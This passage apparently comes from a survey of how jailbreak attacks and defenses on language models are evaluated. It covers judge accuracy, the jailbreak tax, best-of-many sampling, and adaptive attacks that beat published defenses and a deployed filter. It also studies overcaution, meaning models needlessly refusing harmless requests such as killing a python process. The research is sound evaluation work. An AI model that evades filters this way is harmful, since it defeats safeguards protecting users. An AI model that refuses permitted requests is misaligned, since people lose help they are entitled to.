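To test the judge, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 responses from four models under 17 attacks. Five people rated each response, and the median was the reference score. The next table compares some automated judges with these ratings. Bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human score. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the attacks matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and negative values mean a partly reversed order.

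| Judge | Bias | Average error, all responses | Average error, human score above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, small trained model | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |

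The phrase search overrated responses by almost half the scale and tended to rank worse attacks higher. The moderation filter's overall error is misleading because the reported errors imply that people scored only about a quarter of the responses above 0. A judge that rates nearly everything as harmless therefore has a low average error while missing most of the harmful answers.

### Answers that comply but are of poor quality

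Souly and colleagues suspected that the attacks made the answers worse. On a safety-trained model, a low score may reflect either a refusal or a poor answer, so they ran 37 attacks on a model without safety training, which answers forbidden requests even without an attack. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions altered by the attacks. In both tests, the attacks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most.

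A model can still be vulnerable when most attacks have low average scores. The best single attack on GPT-4o averaged 0.74, but choosing the best attack for each request raised the average to 0.95. The second figure is closer to the robust error with rejection. Choosing this way also favours answers that the judge happened to overrate, so 0.95 may be somewhat too high.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) uses questions with known answers to measure separately how often the model answers and how often those answers are correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the attack removes. Suppose an attack gets answers to 60 of 100 questions, and 30 are correct. Accuracy on the answered questions is 50%, so if the model normally gets 80% right, the tax is 37.5%. But the attack's success rate is 30%, because success requires the model to answer and the answer to be correct.

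Jailbreaks reduce the performance of stronger models much less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested 28 attacks on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. The attacks removed 33.1% of the accuracy of Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% of that of Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The paper recommends that developers not rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse as a safeguard. The loss may be larger on longer tasks. In a preliminary test with an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, a subset of the attacks lowered performance by 40% on average.

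Zhu and colleagues also measured whether Anthropic's deployed filter blocked the attacks. The strongest attack passed the filter on 92–100% of prompts, with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. Together these figures come close to testing the whole system, but the filter test used 25 harmful biology prompts and the accuracy test used exam questions. The pass rate also doesn't require a useful answer, so it could include refusals, which the filter had no reason to block.

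*Breaking the Code* (2025) describes a four-stage score for agents that write software: the agent complies, the code is harmful, it has no syntax errors, and it runs. Each stage counts only outputs that passed the earlier ones. Passing the last stage is still a slightly weaker condition than full attack success, because a program can run without errors and not do what the attacker wanted.

### How judge errors change the success rate

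By 2026, researchers mostly used language models, or classifiers trained for the task, to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Mu compared six of these judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. The most accurate, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of responses in the first set and 95.2% in the second. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. The same team built JADES and the first set, which may have favoured JADES, but JADES was also the most accurate on the second set.

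Mu counted partly successful answers as successes, so high agreement doesn't mean a judge can recognize answers that do the task well. Accuracy can also hide errors when successes are rare. In the second set, people labelled 73 of 330 responses as successes, so calling every response a failure would be 78% accurate. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate. Its other reported figures imply that it flagged 85 responses as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so the measured success rate was 26%, compared with a true rate of 22%.

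Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it counts as successes. Take a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 6%. If half the attacks succeed, it reports 48%, which is nearly right. If 1% succeed, it reports 6.8%, so false positives make a strong defense look much weaker than it is.

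The same judge can also be less accurate on one system than another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because it makes more false positives on the first system and misses more successes on the second. They recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and attack. With those figures, an evaluator can correct the estimate:

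α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

### Counting repeated attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attacker can try the same request many times. Some studies count a request as broken if any attempt works. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because one published comparison had compared the best of 392 responses for one attack with a single response for another. The reported success rates of 89% and 31% therefore didn't show which attack was better.

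Counting an attack as successful if any attempt works is reasonable if a real attacker could make as many attempts. But each attempt also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If every response is harmless and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them, 392 responses have a 98% chance of producing at least one apparent success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT's small trained judge had flagged as harmful. The labellers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) They counted an attempt to comply as harmful even when the information was wrong, so a stricter standard would have left fewer successes. One of the attacks took up to 10,000 samples per request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake.

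Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these responses. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack, although Mu measured 88.3% on the first of his sets. Much of the gap is probably due to the selection, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only responses that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. It shows that after a long search, a flagged response is weak evidence of success, but it does not show that judges are wrong half the time on ordinary responses.

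The paper suggests multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. This can overcorrect when a request has several flagged responses. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, five flagged responses have a 71% chance of including at least one real success.

Judges can be more reliable on other tasks. *ASPI* (2026), a study of attacks on agents, reports strong agreement between language-model judges and people on 200 sampled cases. In one condition, two judges agreed perfectly, but agreement was easy to reach because almost no attacks succeeded.

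### Evaluations that overstate robustness

False positives from a judge understate robustness, but other common choices overstate it, such as testing a defense on a fixed set of prompts. *DecipherGuard* (2025) applied ten known attacks to 1,879 harmful prompts and ran the resulting 18,790 prompts through a filter, which blocked 94.05% of them. Nobody had adapted the prompts to that filter, so this was an oblivious attack. Xin and colleagues also ran published attacks in their original form. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses with attacks adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original papers for most of them had reported success rates near zero.

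A fixed test also covers only one kind of use. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that results on single messages did not predict results on longer conversations for any of six models.

Testing a filter and a model separately can also understate how often attacks succeed. Suppose a filter misses 6% of attacks and the model, tested separately, answers 10%. Multiplying the rates gives a success rate of 0.6%, but if the model answers every attack that the filter misses, the true rate is 6%. Xin and colleagues found signs of such an overlap. Attacks rarely worked on two Llama models, but those that did tended to be harder for the filters to detect.

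The evaluation can also mislead if the defense and the judge use the same test. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* points out that an output filter can "solve" any benchmark whose definition of safety is a program. The defender runs that program on each answer and withholds any answer it classifies as unsafe. The measured attack success rate is then zero by construction, even if the program misses many harmful answers. An independent judge, preferably with some human checks, avoids this.

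### Needless refusals

Evaluators also measure how often a system refuses harmless requests, which corresponds to a detector's false positive rate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a programming question that a model may refuse because of the word "kill". The paper also warns that training a model to refuse harmful requests more often can make it refuse harmless ones more often.

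Refusals that contain no refusal phrase cause the same problem here as in scoring attacks. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) labels a response as a refusal if it sounds helpful but withholds the main information. A search for refusal phrases would miss such responses, so it would undercount needless refusals of harmless requests and overcount successful attacks on harmful ones. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) has a five-level scale, from a direct answer to a refusal that extends to related safe requests. The second level includes both hedged answers and refusals that offer a useful alternative, so the measured refusal rate depends on whether that level is counted as refusal.

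The measured refusal rate also depends on the choice of requests. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) averages the rates on two common tests, one with 962 prompts and the other with 214. A model that refused 5% of the first and 10% of the second would average 7.5%, although it would have refused only 5.9% of all the prompts. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) shows that the wording of the instructions can also change the rate, and that some older models refused more than half of the requests in one task when the instructions did not force an answer. Newer models may be hard to compare on the older tests, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as close to saturated for six models.

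Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included harmless questions, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. A test that uses this set counts a helpful answer to that question as a successful attack, while a test for excessive refusal would count a refusal as needless.

Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic. The table shows how six filters handled the prompts without any attack.

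| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation filter | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3, a general reasoning model | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

These false positive rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because most real requests look less like harmful ones. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. PromptGuard's results don't support this, since it flagged every harmless prompt as well. The results for o3 are better evidence, because it accepted 86% of harmless prompts and let through at most 9% of the attempts from any one attack.

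In a complete system, the input filter, the model and the output filter can each reject a harmless request. If they reject 5%, 3% and 2% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the system as a whole rejects 9.7%. An evaluation of the whole system should therefore include its overall rate of needless refusals, and should compare defenses at the same rate, as SR@N does for image detectors. The table doesn't establish whether o3 is a better filter than LlamaGuard, because o3 flags more of both kinds of prompt.
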